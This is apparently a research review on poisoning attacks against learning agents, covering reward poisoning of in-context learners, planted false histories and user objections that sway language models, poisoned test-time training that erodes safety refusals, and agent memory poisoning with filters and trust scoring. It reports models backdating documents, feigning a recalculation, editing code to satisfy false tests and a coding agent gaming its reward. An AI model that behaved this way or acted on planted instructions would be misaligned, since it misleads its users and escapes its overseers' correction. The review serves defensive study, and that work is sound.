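According to *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), the network implicitly infers which problems fit the record, draws one at random, and acts as though it were the real problem. This is called posterior sampling or, for bandits, Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933.

### Steering a good learner

Falsifying rewards after deployment has no effect on an agent whose policy doesn't use them. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) note in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* that earlier research on reward poisoning therefore concentrated on training. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer, however, uses the rewards recorded in its context as training data, so a false reward affects it much as a false training example affects an ordinary learner. Clearing the context undoes the damage, unless the agent has copied the false rewards into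 its notes.

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, show how an attacker can exploit this kind of learning. The attacker chooses the behaviour it wants, imagines a slightly different environment in which that behaviour is the best, and feeds the agent rewards from that environment. An agent that learns well will then learn the behaviour the attacker chose.

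The argument is short for a bandit. Suppose the attacker's chosen arm appears better than every other arm by at least a margin m. Each time the agent picks another arm, it adds at least m to its regret, measured by the rewards it sees. If its total apparent regret is R, then

number of times it picks another arm ≤ R / m.

An agent chooses among five arms with true average rewards of 5/6, 4/6, 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, and an attacker wants it to use the worst. The attacker leaves that arm's rewards alone and lowers the others until they all appear to average −1/3, which is 0.5 below the worst arm's average (m = 0.5). If the agent's apparent regret over 500 turns is 10 points, it picks the other arms at most 20 times. It therefore spends at least 480 turns on the worst arm and loses at least 320 points compared with always using the best one. The attacker falsifies at most 20 rewards, or 4% of the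 total.

The better the agent learns, the smaller R is, and the less feedback the attacker has to falsify. Rakhsha and colleagues prove a similar bound for environments in which actions also change the agent's situation. For a no-regret learner, both the share of steps on which the agent departs from the attacker's policy and the average amount of manipulation per step shrink towards zero. The attacker has to know how the real environment works, but not which algorithm the learner uses. In a simulation with four situations and two actions, a standard learner came to follow the attacker's policy almost all the time. The attack required a lot of manipulation only when the attacker also altered the rewards for the behaviour it wanted, since it then had to keep altering them after the agent had adopted that behaviour.

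An attacker can also change what happens after an action, for instance by delaying a supplier's deliveries. Rakhsha and colleagues find that changing the rewards can always make the attacker's chosen behaviour look best, but changing what happens after an action can't always do so. The longer version of their paper, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), finds that combining the two can take less manipulation than using either alone.

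This attacker is very powerful because it can falsify any reward. The theory also assumes that the learner learns well in the false environment. A learner with prior information that no arm can average below zero might treat an arm that seems to average −1/3 as suspicious.

### What happens when 40% of rewards may be false

Sasnauskas and colleagues tested a weaker attacker against the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. Each episode was a five-armed bandit of 500 turns. On each turn there was a 40% chance that the agent would see the attacker's number instead of the true reward, and the attacker could not choose which turns these were. In the simplest version, the attacker picked one amount for each arm and added it to that arm's reward on those turns. The attacker was penalized if the square root of the sum of the squared amounts exceeded 3, a generous limit given that the arms' true average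 rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The researchers trained attackers to reduce the agent's true rewards, and trained a second version of the agent alongside them. In each round, 200 attackers falsified the records of 200 bandits and adjusted their methods, while the agent practised using the falsified records to identify the arm that was actually best. In the final test, the agent faced attackers from a separate run of the experiment.

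Under attack, the ordinary model's regret was 59.4 and the adversarially trained model's was 24.2. Without an attack, the figures were 11.5 and 13.0. An agent that picked arms at random would have an expected regret of about 167, or (5/6 − 1/2) × 500, because the best of five random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 5/6 and a random pick averages 1/2. Learning from partly false rewards was therefore still far better than not learning.

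Ordinary Thompson sampling had the lowest regret of all the methods without an attack, at 8.7, and the highest when an attacker had trained against it, at 94.3. This is consistent with good learners being reliable targets, although the other methods follow that pattern less closely. An algorithm designed to resist false data by discarding each arm's highest and lowest rewards before averaging still had a regret of 82.5.

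The adversarially trained model had an advantage over these methods because it had learned what uncorrupted rewards look like in this family of problems. Suppose an arm's true average reward is 0.8 and the attacker subtracts 1.5 from 40% of its rewards. The observed average drops to 0.2. But the false rewards cluster around −0.7, and even an arm with a true average of zero would give a reward of −0.7 or less only about 1% of the time. A learner that knows this can largely ignore the false rewards. Sasnauskas and colleagues similarly explain that implausible false rewards are ineffective against a learner with a good idea of which problems are likely.

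The training helped only with the kind of corruption it covered, so the adversarially trained model coped better with a deliberate attack than with random interference. When the researchers replaced the trained attacker with one that chose its amounts at random, the adversarially trained model's regret was 38.7, slightly higher than the ordinary model's 37.2.

### An attacker that watches the agent

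A more capable attacker can read the whole history of the episode and decide what to report each time. Sasnauskas and colleagues built one from the same kind of transformer as the agent. The table shows each model's regret at different probabilities that the attacker can falsify a reward. The researchers trained separate models and attackers for each row.

| Chance of falsification | Ordinary model, simple attacker | Ordinary model, adaptive attacker | Model trained against simple attackers, adaptive attacker | Model trained against adaptive attackers, adaptive attacker |
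|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22.2 | 60.2 | 44.6 | 21.5 |
| 20% | 34.6 | 71.3 | 54.7 | 26.6 |
| 40% | 61.6 | 97.9 | 88.1 | 37.1 |

An adaptive attacker that could falsify 10% of the rewards, about 50 in an episode, did as much damage to the ordinary model as a simple attacker that could falsify 40%. The number of false entries is therefore a poor measure of how safe a record is. The attackers in this table had trained against the adversarially trained models, so an attacker trained against the ordinary model might have damaged it more.

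Training against simple attackers gave no clear protection from adaptive ones, since the regrets of 97.9 and 88.1 at 40% each have a margin of error of about 20. Training against adaptive attackers worked much better, but it seems to have made the model worse when nobody was attacking. Its regret without an attack was 21.3, compared with 13.8 for the model trained against simple attackers and 12.1 for the ordinary one. The 21.3 has a margin of error of 9, so it is uncertain how much worse the model became.

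If these averages are right, a developer should choose the model trained against adaptive attackers over the ordinary one if more than about 13% of episodes will involve this kind of attack. Below that, the extra 9 points it loses in each honest episode add up to more than the 61 it saves in each attacked one.

Adversarial training also worked on some other problems. In one, the average rewards of ten arms all depended on the same two hidden numbers. A simple attacker raised the ordinary model's regret from 3.4 to 71.4, while the adversarially trained model's regret was 3.9 without an attack and 2.5 with one. This shared dependence presumably helped, because a false reward for one arm conflicts with true rewards from the others. In a small grid world where the agent had to find the better of two goals, an attack cut the ordinary model's average reward from 307 to 144. The adversarially trained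 model earned 242 under attack and 267 without one, about 13% less than the ordinary model earned without an attack.

This kind of training requires knowing the right answer. When the researchers replaced 30% of the correct answers with the second-best arm, the model's regret under the simple attack rose from 24.2 to 41.2. A developer can generate as many bandits as necessary and look up the best arm in each, but has no comparable supply of shops with a known best way to run them. *Efficiently Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Generalization and Adaptation* proposes an alternative that requires less computation, adding hostile variations of the training environments to the pretraining data instead of searching fully for the worst case.

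### False feedback in words

A language model usually gets feedback as an error message, a failed test or a user's complaint, not as a number between 0 and 1. It also has far less information about how honest feedback is distributed than a network trained on thousands of nearly identical bandit problems.

*COBALT* (2026) gave coding models incorrect test cases. The models could change only their programs, so a model with a correct program should have kept it despite the failed test. The latest models at the time often changed their code to satisfy the false test. Training on examples with falsified tests reduced this but did not eliminate it.

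Feedback can mislead a model without containing any evidence. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which users objected to the answers of two small models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family. After an objection, the models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one 41.8% and 43.1% of the time, but when their first answer was wrong, they switched to the correct one only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time. The comparison is slightly unfair because a model that abandons a wrong answer can switch to another wrong one. An appeal to authority was not clearly more effective than simple disagreement, so an attacker wouldn't need an elaborate pretext.

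*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) gives a small example in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to follow an arithmetic procedure for 54 rounds and say whether the result was above or below 93.5. The true result was 87. The model miscalculated and got 93, but it still correctly answered "below". The user then said they were fairly confident that this answer was wrong. The model said it would recalculate carefully, but it showed no calculation and gave a new result of 94, which is on the wrong side of 93.5. Someone reading the log later might think the feedback had prompted a check.

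How easily models give up correct answers also depends on the subject. *Who Flips?* (2026) challenged models' correct answers with plausible arguments for wrong ones, and the models changed their answers more often in moral disputes, security studies and law than in mathematics. Most of a shop agent's decisions, such as whether a customer deserves a refund, are closer to law than to mathematics.

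The most striking recent results involve false precedents. *History Anchors* (2026) tested whether a record of earlier misconduct would lead 17 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to behave badly. In one scenario, a graduate student has been discarding inconvenient survey responses, and an adviser asks for the raw data. With a clean context, 16 of the 17 models provided it. In the "consistency" condition, where the researchers had the earlier misconduct steer the decision, 13 models switched to a dishonest response. Nine of these chose the worst available response, backdating a document to make the exclusions look planned.

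In another scenario, about reporting an outbreak, 12 models refused to do the wrong thing with a clean context, but 11 of them did it in the consistency condition. These scenarios were chosen to illustrate the problem, so their rates are not typical. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the wrong thing in the outbreak scenario but resisted in 86 of the other scenarios.

In Cheng and colleagues' mathematics experiments, a bad history affected the strongest models least. The pattern was nearly reversed in the survey scenario, where Claude Haiku 4.5 and the two smallest versions of GPT-5.4 returned the raw data, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and both Gemini models chose to backdate the document. Perhaps stronger models are better at working out what a record implies they should do next, which helps an attacker when the record is false. In mathematics, a model can check the answer for itself, whatever the record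 contains.

None of these experiments gives a figure comparable to the 10% in the bandit table. They mostly measure the effect of one objection or one planted history, and they don't vary the share of the context that is false. Misleading a language model may not take a large share, since one line of disagreement was enough to change Haiku's answer.

### When the agent should ignore its feedback

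An agent that picked one of the five arms arbitrarily and stayed with it would have an expected regret of 167, the same as a random picker. Every learner in the bandit experiments did better than that on average, even under the strongest attacks. But developers don't normally choose a fixed policy arbitrarily. If they already know a good arm, a policy that always uses it has an expected regret of 500 times the gap between that arm's average and the best arm's.

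Under the adaptive 40% attack, a fixed policy would have beaten the ordinary model if its arm was within about 0.20 of the best. The second-best of five arms is usually good enough, since it trails the best by 1/6 on average and so loses 83 points. To beat the model trained against adaptive attackers, the arm would have to be within 0.07 of the best. Without an attack, it would have to be within 0.024 to beat the ordinary model.

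How often attacks happen therefore matters as much as how bad they are. Always using an arm that loses 83 points beats the ordinary model only if more than 83% of episodes are under attack. An arm within 0.05 of the best loses 25 points, and beats the ordinary model if more than about 15% of episodes are under attack. The model trained against adaptive attackers would do slightly better than that arm until about 23% of episodes were under attack.

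If the attacker can falsify enough of the rewards, no amount of training helps. Suppose it can falsify 80% of them and knows how each arm behaves. It replaces each reward it can falsify with one drawn from one of the other four arms, chosen at random. Every arm then appears to give rewards from the same mixture of all five, so the record contains no information about which arm is best, and no learner can expect to do better than a random pick. A learner that relies on the record can do much worse against a different attack, such as the one that made it lose 320 points in the earlier example. Always choosing the same better-than-average arm would be safer than relying on the record.

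Suppose a user objects to every answer, right or wrong. A model that answers correctly 80% of the time, and responds to objections as the two small language models did, would be right only about half the time afterwards. Responding this way would raise its accuracy only if fewer than about a quarter of its first answers were correct. Against such a user, a model that is usually right should keep its answer unless the objection includes something it can check. Responding is much more useful if users object mainly when the model is wrong, but an attacker has no reason to be so selective.

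## Is it riskier to update the weights during use?

Clearing the context removes false rewards from an agent that learns only in context, but if an agent trains on its inputs, the effect of those rewards stays in its weights. If many users share those weights, one person's misleading input can change the answers everyone else gets.

Training requires a measure of error, but nobody supplies the right answers during use. Test-time training methods therefore compute a substitute measure from the input itself, and much of their risk comes from what that measure doesn't capture.

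### Training without the answer

Much of the early work concerned image classifiers, which often fail when conditions change, for instance in fog. Cong, He and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, describe a method known simply as TTT, which works as follows:

1. An image arrives without a label.
2. The program turns it by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and the network guesses the angle of each copy. The program knows the right angles because it turned the copies itself.
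3. A gradient step changes the weights slightly to make these guesses more accurate.
4. The network classifies the image with the new weights.

Guessing angles and classifying objects use many of the same layers, so practice at one tends to help the other.

Test-time adaptation is the broader term, and also covers methods that adjust only a small part of the network. One of the simplest, TENT, tries to make the network more confident. It reduces the entropy of the prediction,

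−Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the probability the network gives to class k. A prediction of 60% cat and 40% dog has an entropy of 0.67, and 90% cat and 10% dog has 0.33. TENT therefore pushes the network from the first prediction towards the second, even if the animal is a dog.

Updating the weights during use often works well. In Cong and colleagues' tests, a frozen network classified only 19.2% of images with badly distorted contrast correctly. After TENT adapted it to 40 batches of such images, it got 84.3% right.

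The improvement builds up because each update starts from the previous one:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η ∇L(xₜ; θₜ₋₁),

where θₜ is the weights after input xₜ, L is the substitute objective and η sets the size of the step. The weights that answer the eighth user have been through a training step on the seventh user's image, whatever that image was.

### Ten poisoned images

Cong and colleagues showed in 2023 how an attacker could use this. The attacker could upload images but could not see the model's weights, its answers or anyone else's images. To attack TTT, the attacker trained its own network on different data and altered images until that network misjudged their angles. The same images also misled the target model, and a hundred of them cut its accuracy on blurred images from about 64% to 27%.

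In their best-known result, ten poisoned images reduced a model's accuracy on ordinary images from 76.20% to 41.83%. The detailed results show this drop for DUA, a method that keeps running averages of the network's internal signals and takes no gradient steps, although the paper's introduction attributes it to TTT. Adding random noise to images was enough to poison DUA.

Three of the four defences the researchers tried failed: reducing the number of colours, resizing the images at random, and compressing them. The fourth, training the model on poisoned images in advance, stopped the attack from lowering the model's accuracy, but the model was less accurate to begin with and each round of training took about 13 times as long. The paper classes all four as ineffective, which seems too harsh a judgement of the fourth.

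The damage also wore off as the model received unpoisoned images. DUA classified 66.2% of blurred images correctly after receiving 500 poisoned images followed by 500 unpoisoned ones, compared with 44.4% when the order was reversed. The headline figure comes from a model that had just seen ten poisoned images in a row, with no images after them. In a test where each batch had a 20% chance of being poisoned, TENT lost 2.9 points on ordinary images and 11.6 on those with distorted contrast.

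### A more realistic attacker

Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that earlier experiments had made attacks too easy. In an attack called DIA, the attacker could read the model's weights as they changed and see other users' images. Cong and colleagues had delivered all their poisoned data before normal use began. Su and colleagues gave their attacker only the model's original weights and its outputs for the attacker's own uploads, and mixed the poisoned images into a stream of harmless ones.

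The table shows how often five methods misclassified other users' distorted images. The frozen model was wrong 43.8% of the time.

| Method | No attack | DIA | Cong and colleagues' attack | Worst of seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7% | 26.0% | 33.8% | 73.9% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 18.9% | 23.4% | 45.2% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 26.8% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.7% | 16.6% | 18.3% |
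| ROID | 16.4% | 17.8% | 18.8% | 19.1% |

Under these conditions, the older attacks did little harm to the more advanced methods. Even under the worst attack, CoTTA and ROID made fewer than half as many errors as the frozen model. But a new attack by Su and colleagues made TENT perform much worse than not adapting.

Hiding the current weights gave little protection, because the attacker could train a copy of the model to match its replies. Poison designed on that copy gave TENT an error rate of 73.9%, about the same as poison designed on the current weights (73.6%). Poison designed on the original weights produced only 37.3%.

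The other two assumptions probably mattered more. An attacker who can see the rest of a batch can tailor poison to those images without changing the model in any lasting way. If the attacker goes first, there are no earlier honest inputs to dilute the poison. But Su and colleagues did not vary these assumptions one at a time, and they did not test TTT or DUA, so we can't directly revise the 34-point drop from their results.

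Whether adapting helps also depends on the task. On a harder set of images with 1,000 classes, TENT was wrong 78.0% of the time under its worst attack, which was still better than the frozen model's 82.1%. On a set with 100 classes, TENT was wrong 60.3% of the time even without an attacker, compared with 46.2% for the frozen model.

Su and colleagues also added precautions to TENT one by one and measured its error rates under their two strongest attacks. Without precautions, these were 73.9% and 54.1%. Ignoring images the network was unsure about reduced them to 35.9% and 46.2%, and also requiring consistent answers for altered copies of an image reduced them to 20.1% and 24.0%. Finally, they guided the updates with a second copy of the weights, which moved only a thousandth of the way towards the latest version at each step. This reduced the error rates to 19.8% and 20.2%, about the same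 as with no attack. Slow learning helped in the repeated games for a similar reason, since a single deceptive input can't change the learner much.

### Why adaptive defences looked strong

Those last figures come from attacks that were not designed to beat all three precautions together. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) shows why that matters by re-examining nine defences against tiny, deliberate changes to an image's pixels. Seven tried to clean up each image before classifying it, and two adjusted the network's internal workings. None was significantly better than a good fixed model, and four weakened the model they were protecting. The nine defences also took between 2 and 518 times as long per image.

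The original tests had often used attacks designed for the fixed model. One defence, which corrects the network's internal signals as an image passes through, resisted 34.5% of attacks designed without accounting for the correction. When Croce and colleagues designed attacks that accounted for it, the defence resisted 5.6%.

Attackers usually look for a harmful change by following the gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the answer. Another problem is that a defence that adds many steps of its own can hide the gradient without making the answer more reliable. One of the nine defences adjusts each image to make the network more confident in its first guess, which almost never changes the guess. Its reported accuracy under attack was 79.2%. An attack based only on the final answer, not the confidence, reduced this to 66.6%, the same as for the fixed model.

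These defences show that an adaptive agent needs testing against an attacker who knows how it adapts. They treat each image separately, so they don't show what happens when changes build up.

### Language models that vote on their own answers

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, an equivalent of TENT's approach for language models. The model answers the same question 64 times, and the method treats the most common answer as correct. Answers that match it receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0, and the method updates the model's weights to increase the reward.

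On problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, this method raised the accuracy of a model with seven billion weights from 12.9% to 40.2%. The model trained on the questions themselves but never saw an answer key. It became more accurate than its original majority votes, because the votes improved along with the model. But on a set of graduate-level science questions, the same model's accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

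Voting goes wrong when the model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one. Suppose it gives the right answer 30% of the time, one wrong answer 40% of the time, and scattered other answers the rest of the time. With 64 tries, the wrong answer wins the vote about 80% of the time. With 1,000 it wins almost always, so collecting more votes makes the training signal worse. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate this bias from the random error of a small sample. They reduce the effect of random error by updating more cautiously when the vote is unreliable, but find that the bias generally can't be identified without outside information. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding an answer only when agreement is strong, which should help with close votes but not with a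 mistake the model makes consistently.

Exploits often rely on mistakes that the agent makes confidently or in most of its attempts. KataGo was over 99% sure of winning in the games it lost to the ring attack, so a method that rewarded its confidence would have reinforced the error. If a shop agent grants an undeserved discount in 60% of its sampled replies, training it on the majority answer would make it grant the discount more often. To learn from being exploited, the agent needs an outside signal, such as the money it lost.

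### What happens to safety training

In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) measured this amplification in five small models, the largest with eight billion weights. They mixed harmful requests, worded to get around a model's refusals, into the maths problems the models were training on. After training, one model complied with 2% of the requests in one collection, down from 36%, but with 94% of those in another, up from 82%. In both cases, the vote reinforced whatever the model already did most of the time.

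Harmless material also had side effects. When the researchers added ordinary instructions to the maths problems, another model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 4% to 20%, perhaps because the training rewarded following instructions in general. Its maths score fell from 22.0% before any training to 16.9%, whereas training on maths alone raised it to 31.5%. Training on maths alone usually had little effect on safety.

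A deliberate attacker could do more by attaching harmful requests to maths problems, so that a single vote rewarded both answers. This raised one model's compliance with a separate set of harmful requests from about 1% to 45%. A simple filter that rewarded only numerical answers did not stop the attack, because the combined answers contained numbers.

Resetting the weights after every answer prevents such changes from building up, but training before an answer can still make that answer unsafe. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) trained models briefly on a user's prompt, had them answer it, and then restored their original weights. With ten attempts at each harmful request, the share of requests that produced at least one unsafe answer rose from 4% to 17% on average, although the two largest models were almost unaffected. When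 users could also supply training material, the average rose above 90%, and the two largest models also became vulnerable.

The same researchers propose a check that the service provider can run. It measures how likely the model is to produce a private set of harmful answers before and after each update, and flags the update if those answers have become much more likely. In their tests it caught every malicious update and wrongly flagged at most 2% of harmless ones. They acknowledge that an attacker who learned or guessed the private set could probably get around it.

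### Products that train on live use

The coding company Cursor already updates models from live use, though not between one request and the next. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

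In a simplified version of the reward, the model earns 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and nothing for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should speak up only if p is above 25%. Suppose honest users accept a certain kind of suggestion 30% of the time. If attackers supplied a fifth of the responses and rejected everything, the rate would drop to 24% and the model would learn to keep quiet. But a fifth of all requests would be 80 million a day, and an account making 10,000 would supply only 0.0025%. Attackers would have a better chance with something few people use, such as an obscure programming library, where a small number of accounts could provide most of the feedback.

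Cursor's larger coding agent, Composer, shows that the feedback can go wrong without an attacker. At first, its training discarded any example in which the model had made an invalid tool call. The model learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It later learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues caught this through monitoring and changed the reward. They also report modest gains for an updated version, with 2.28% more of the agent's edits surviving in users' code and 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

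Both systems pool feedback from many users, and Composer's developers test each version before release, so they are less exposed than a model that trains on one person's input and immediately answers the next person. Language models still seem to be updated that way mostly in research. In May 2026, Antonelli and colleagues noted that no company offered a dedicated service for test-time training, so researchers used ordinary fine-tuning services.

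### Weights compared with context

| | Context | Weights reset after each input | Weights carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long a bad lesson lasts | Until someone clears or deletes the text | One answer | Until later training dilutes it or someone restores an old copy |
| Whose answers it affects | Those in the same episode | Those to the input that caused it | Those to everyone who shares the weights |
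| How to undo it | Delete the text | The reset undoes it | Restore an old copy and lose the good changes made since |
| How to find it | Read the text | Test the model before and after | Test the model, then work out which of many inputs was to blame |

For a single answer, adapting through context may be no safer than updating the weights. Dherin and colleagues showed that some context has the same effect as a small edit to the weights. One planted history was also enough to make strong models behave dishonestly. The larger difference is how easily a developer can trace the problem afterwards. If a false claim in the context misled an agent, the developer can search the log for it. After a gradient step, there is no such text to find, so the developer has to infer what changed from the model's behaviour, and a test can only find a change that it covers.

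The main reason to put experience into weights is that a longer context takes more compute to process. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a language model that attends directly to about the last 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and compresses older text into its weights as it reads. With 128,000 tokens of context, it ran 2.7 times as fast as a comparable model that attends to everything, and it predicted text at least as well. But compression loses many details, and the detail that matters after an exploit may be one customer's unsupported claim. The design does limit what an update can overwrite, because only a quarter of the network's blocks change and each of those has a second, frozen part to preserve what the model learned before.

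An agent has less to gain from weight updates when its whole episode fits in its context. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiments, adding weight updates to a context that already held past attempts raised the success rate by only about two points. For a shop agent with a day's worth of messages, a gain that small would hardly justify the risk of letting customers retrain the model, particularly if every branch of the shop uses the same weights.

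## What changes when lessons are kept after the episode?

If an agent learns only in its context, a customer's false claim that it learned to reject on Monday may work again on Tuesday, because the agent starts the day with an empty context. Designers therefore add memory that persists between episodes. A saved note can prevent the same loss for months, or cause losses for just as long if it is false.

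### How a note gets in and comes back out

Suppose a shop agent reads an email saying that a supplier has changed its bank details, and stores a short note of the change. Weeks later, when the agent has to pay the supplier, its retrieval system finds the note because it resembles the task, and the agent sends the money to the new account. The email is no longer in the context, so the agent sees only a note from its own memory. If the email was false, every payment to that supplier goes to the wrong account until someone notices, even though the attacker sent only one message.

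Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four ways for outside text to enter an agent's memory:

- The agent follows an instruction in the text to remember something.
- It applies a standing rule from its developer, such as "save useful information".
- It summarises a session when the context fills up or the session ends, and the summary mixes trusted and untrusted material.
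- It turns a task it has completed into a reusable procedure.

A false procedure can do more damage than a false fact because the agent carries it out step by step. Some agents also revise their procedures after each use and treat any step that ran without an error as sound, so a planted step becomes better established every time it runs.

### Storing a false note and acting on it

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) gave six models documents containing text designed to make them save a false statement about the user. When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored false preferences or beliefs in 99.8% of 500 attempts and Kimi K2.6 in 95.0%. The researchers had used other models to refine this text over many rounds. A simpler attack from earlier work succeeded only 4.2% of the time on GPT-5.5.

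A stored note does harm only if the agent later retrieves it and acts on it. In later conversations on a related subject, the retrieval system found GPT-5.5's false memory 92% of the time, and once the memory was retrieved, the model's behaviour reflected it 54% of the time. Multiplying the three rates gives about 50%, half the headline figure. In unrelated conversations, retrieval was rare and GPT-5.5's behaviour never reflected the false memory. Across the six models, the whole attack succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of related conversations. For false memories meant to change an agent's actions, such as how it handles files, the range was 3.0% to 66.0%.

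Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 6.5% of these action-changing memories, but when the researchers put one in its context for a related task, it followed the memory 60% of the time. Its resistance therefore came mostly from not storing them. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) reports an even wider gap between storage and action. The agents saved a planted rule in 2,517 of 2,520 runs, but the share that acted on it depended heavily on the defence, falling to 11.1% with a sandbox around the memory.

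Dash and colleagues found that memory design matters a great deal when they tested two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, on the same model. HERMES saves more freely and loads its memory into every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to. HERMES stored the planted content in 66.7% of cases and later acted on 64.7% of what it had stored, compared with 34.3% and 17.4% for OpenClaw. Combining the two rates for each type of attack and then averaging gives an overall attack success rate of about 43% for HERMES and 5% for OpenClaw. They conclude that agents which store and retrieve more readily are easier to exploit, but that the same behavior helps them with long tasks. The study covers only two systems, but the comparison is fairly convincing because both ran on the same model.

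### One planted text, many later tasks

In *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna read a single planted text during an ordinary task, then carried out about eight more tasks on average in the same area, such as banking or travel. The table gives the results for five memory systems, each tested with text that the researchers had refined against it.

| Memory system | Runs in which it stored the text | Later tasks in which it retrieved the text | Later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted | Runs with at least one such task |
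|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9% | 93.4% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 30.6% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 95.7% | 72.2% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 77.4% | 71.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 98.9% | 92.8% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

With A-MEM, one exposure changed the agent's behaviour in about three later tasks per run. Graphiti stored the text every time but was the least affected, probably because its search returns short facts about how things are related and often leaves out the original passage.

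The planted content can also multiply, because when the agent acts on a false note, the record of that task goes into memory and may become another note with the same message. With A-MEM, such copies appeared in 63% of the later tasks in which the system retrieved planted content.

Poisoned memories have less effect when the agent also holds many older, harmless ones. The researchers also ran longer series that mixed all four areas of work, after filling the memory with about 48 earlier conversations. The agent then did what the attacker wanted in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and in none with Letta. But with Memora it still did so at least once in 45% of runs, so a low rate per task can still mean a high chance of some harm over a long deployment.

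An agent may also recognise a planted instruction and leave it where it is. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in files that two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, read at the start of a session or consult during it. In ten trials, Claude Opus 4.7 never followed an instruction to expose a private key, but it never deleted the instruction either. A later session might then read it with a cheaper model, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which followed the same instruction in 60% of first sessions and in every second session, apparently because the code from its first session served as a precedent. However, early attempts to make the two coding agents overwrite their own memory files with outside text did not easily succeed, so the storage rates in *Hidden in Memory* don't apply to every kind of memory.

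### What filters miss

One defence is to check each note before storing it. This works better when a false note contains explicit signs of an attack, such as an instruction to remember something. Dash and colleagues tested four existing detectors, and the best one caught 84% of attacks with such signs but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or past experience. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts.

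The attack in *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) used only plain false statements, such as that a user has 15 playlists when the true number is 20. A filter that caught 83% of hidden instructions in another test let through all 360 false statements. A filter that reads only the statement cannot detect that the number is wrong. The false statements made up 1.2% of the memory, but accuracy on questions about past conversations fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. The attacker had worded them like the likely questions, so one of them was the top search result every time.

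Harm can also be spread over several notes. One note might record that a shop has a trade discount, another that the discount is 40%, and a third that a certain customer qualifies. Each looks harmless alone. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,227 cases on ten models and found that checks made when notes were stored stopped many single false notes but often missed notes that were harmful only in combination or only in a particular later situation. Blocking every such note would also block much of what makes a memory useful.

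Filtering at retrieval has a similar limit. *SMSR* (2026) proves, under a standard assumption about text search, that no fixed filter based only on a note's content can guarantee safety against an attacker with unlimited attempts. It concludes that the system must record each note's origin when storing it.

### Using the source of a note

Karunanidhi's system does record the origin, and it ranks notes partly by

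score = w · similarity + t · trust,

where similarity is how closely the note matches the question, and w and t are weights. Trust is 0.7 for notes from the user's own conversations and 0 for notes from outside sources. An outside note therefore outranks a trusted one if its advantage in similarity is greater than 0.7t/w.

The default weights, w = 0.60 and t = 0.15, set this threshold at 0.175. The false statements had an advantage of 0.32, so the defence had no measurable effect. Changing the weights to w = 0.45 and t = 0.35 raised the threshold to 0.544, and accuracy under attack recovered to 47.5%. But the new weights also excluded true notes from outside sources. When the correct answers came from such sources and there was no attack, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of retrieved notes that can come from outside, but has not tested this.

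Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, combine the source with the type of content. One of their settings calculates

risk = type × (1 − origin),

and rejects notes with a risk of 0.6 or more. Instructions have a type score of 1 and facts have 0. The user has an origin score of 1 and an untrusted email has 0.2. An instruction from an untrusted email has a risk of 0.8, so the system rejects it. Contact details have a type score of only 0.1, though, so a false email address for a colleague, which is the paper's own example of an attack, has a risk of 0.08 and passes this test. The researchers report that their defences as a whole, which include a stricter checklist and a second check at retrieval, greatly reduce successful attacks at little cost to usefulness.

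A system can also use a note's wording to estimate how much to trust it, but *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) finds that a false note written in a confident tone gets a high score. The paper's remedy is to use the lower of the content score and the source score.

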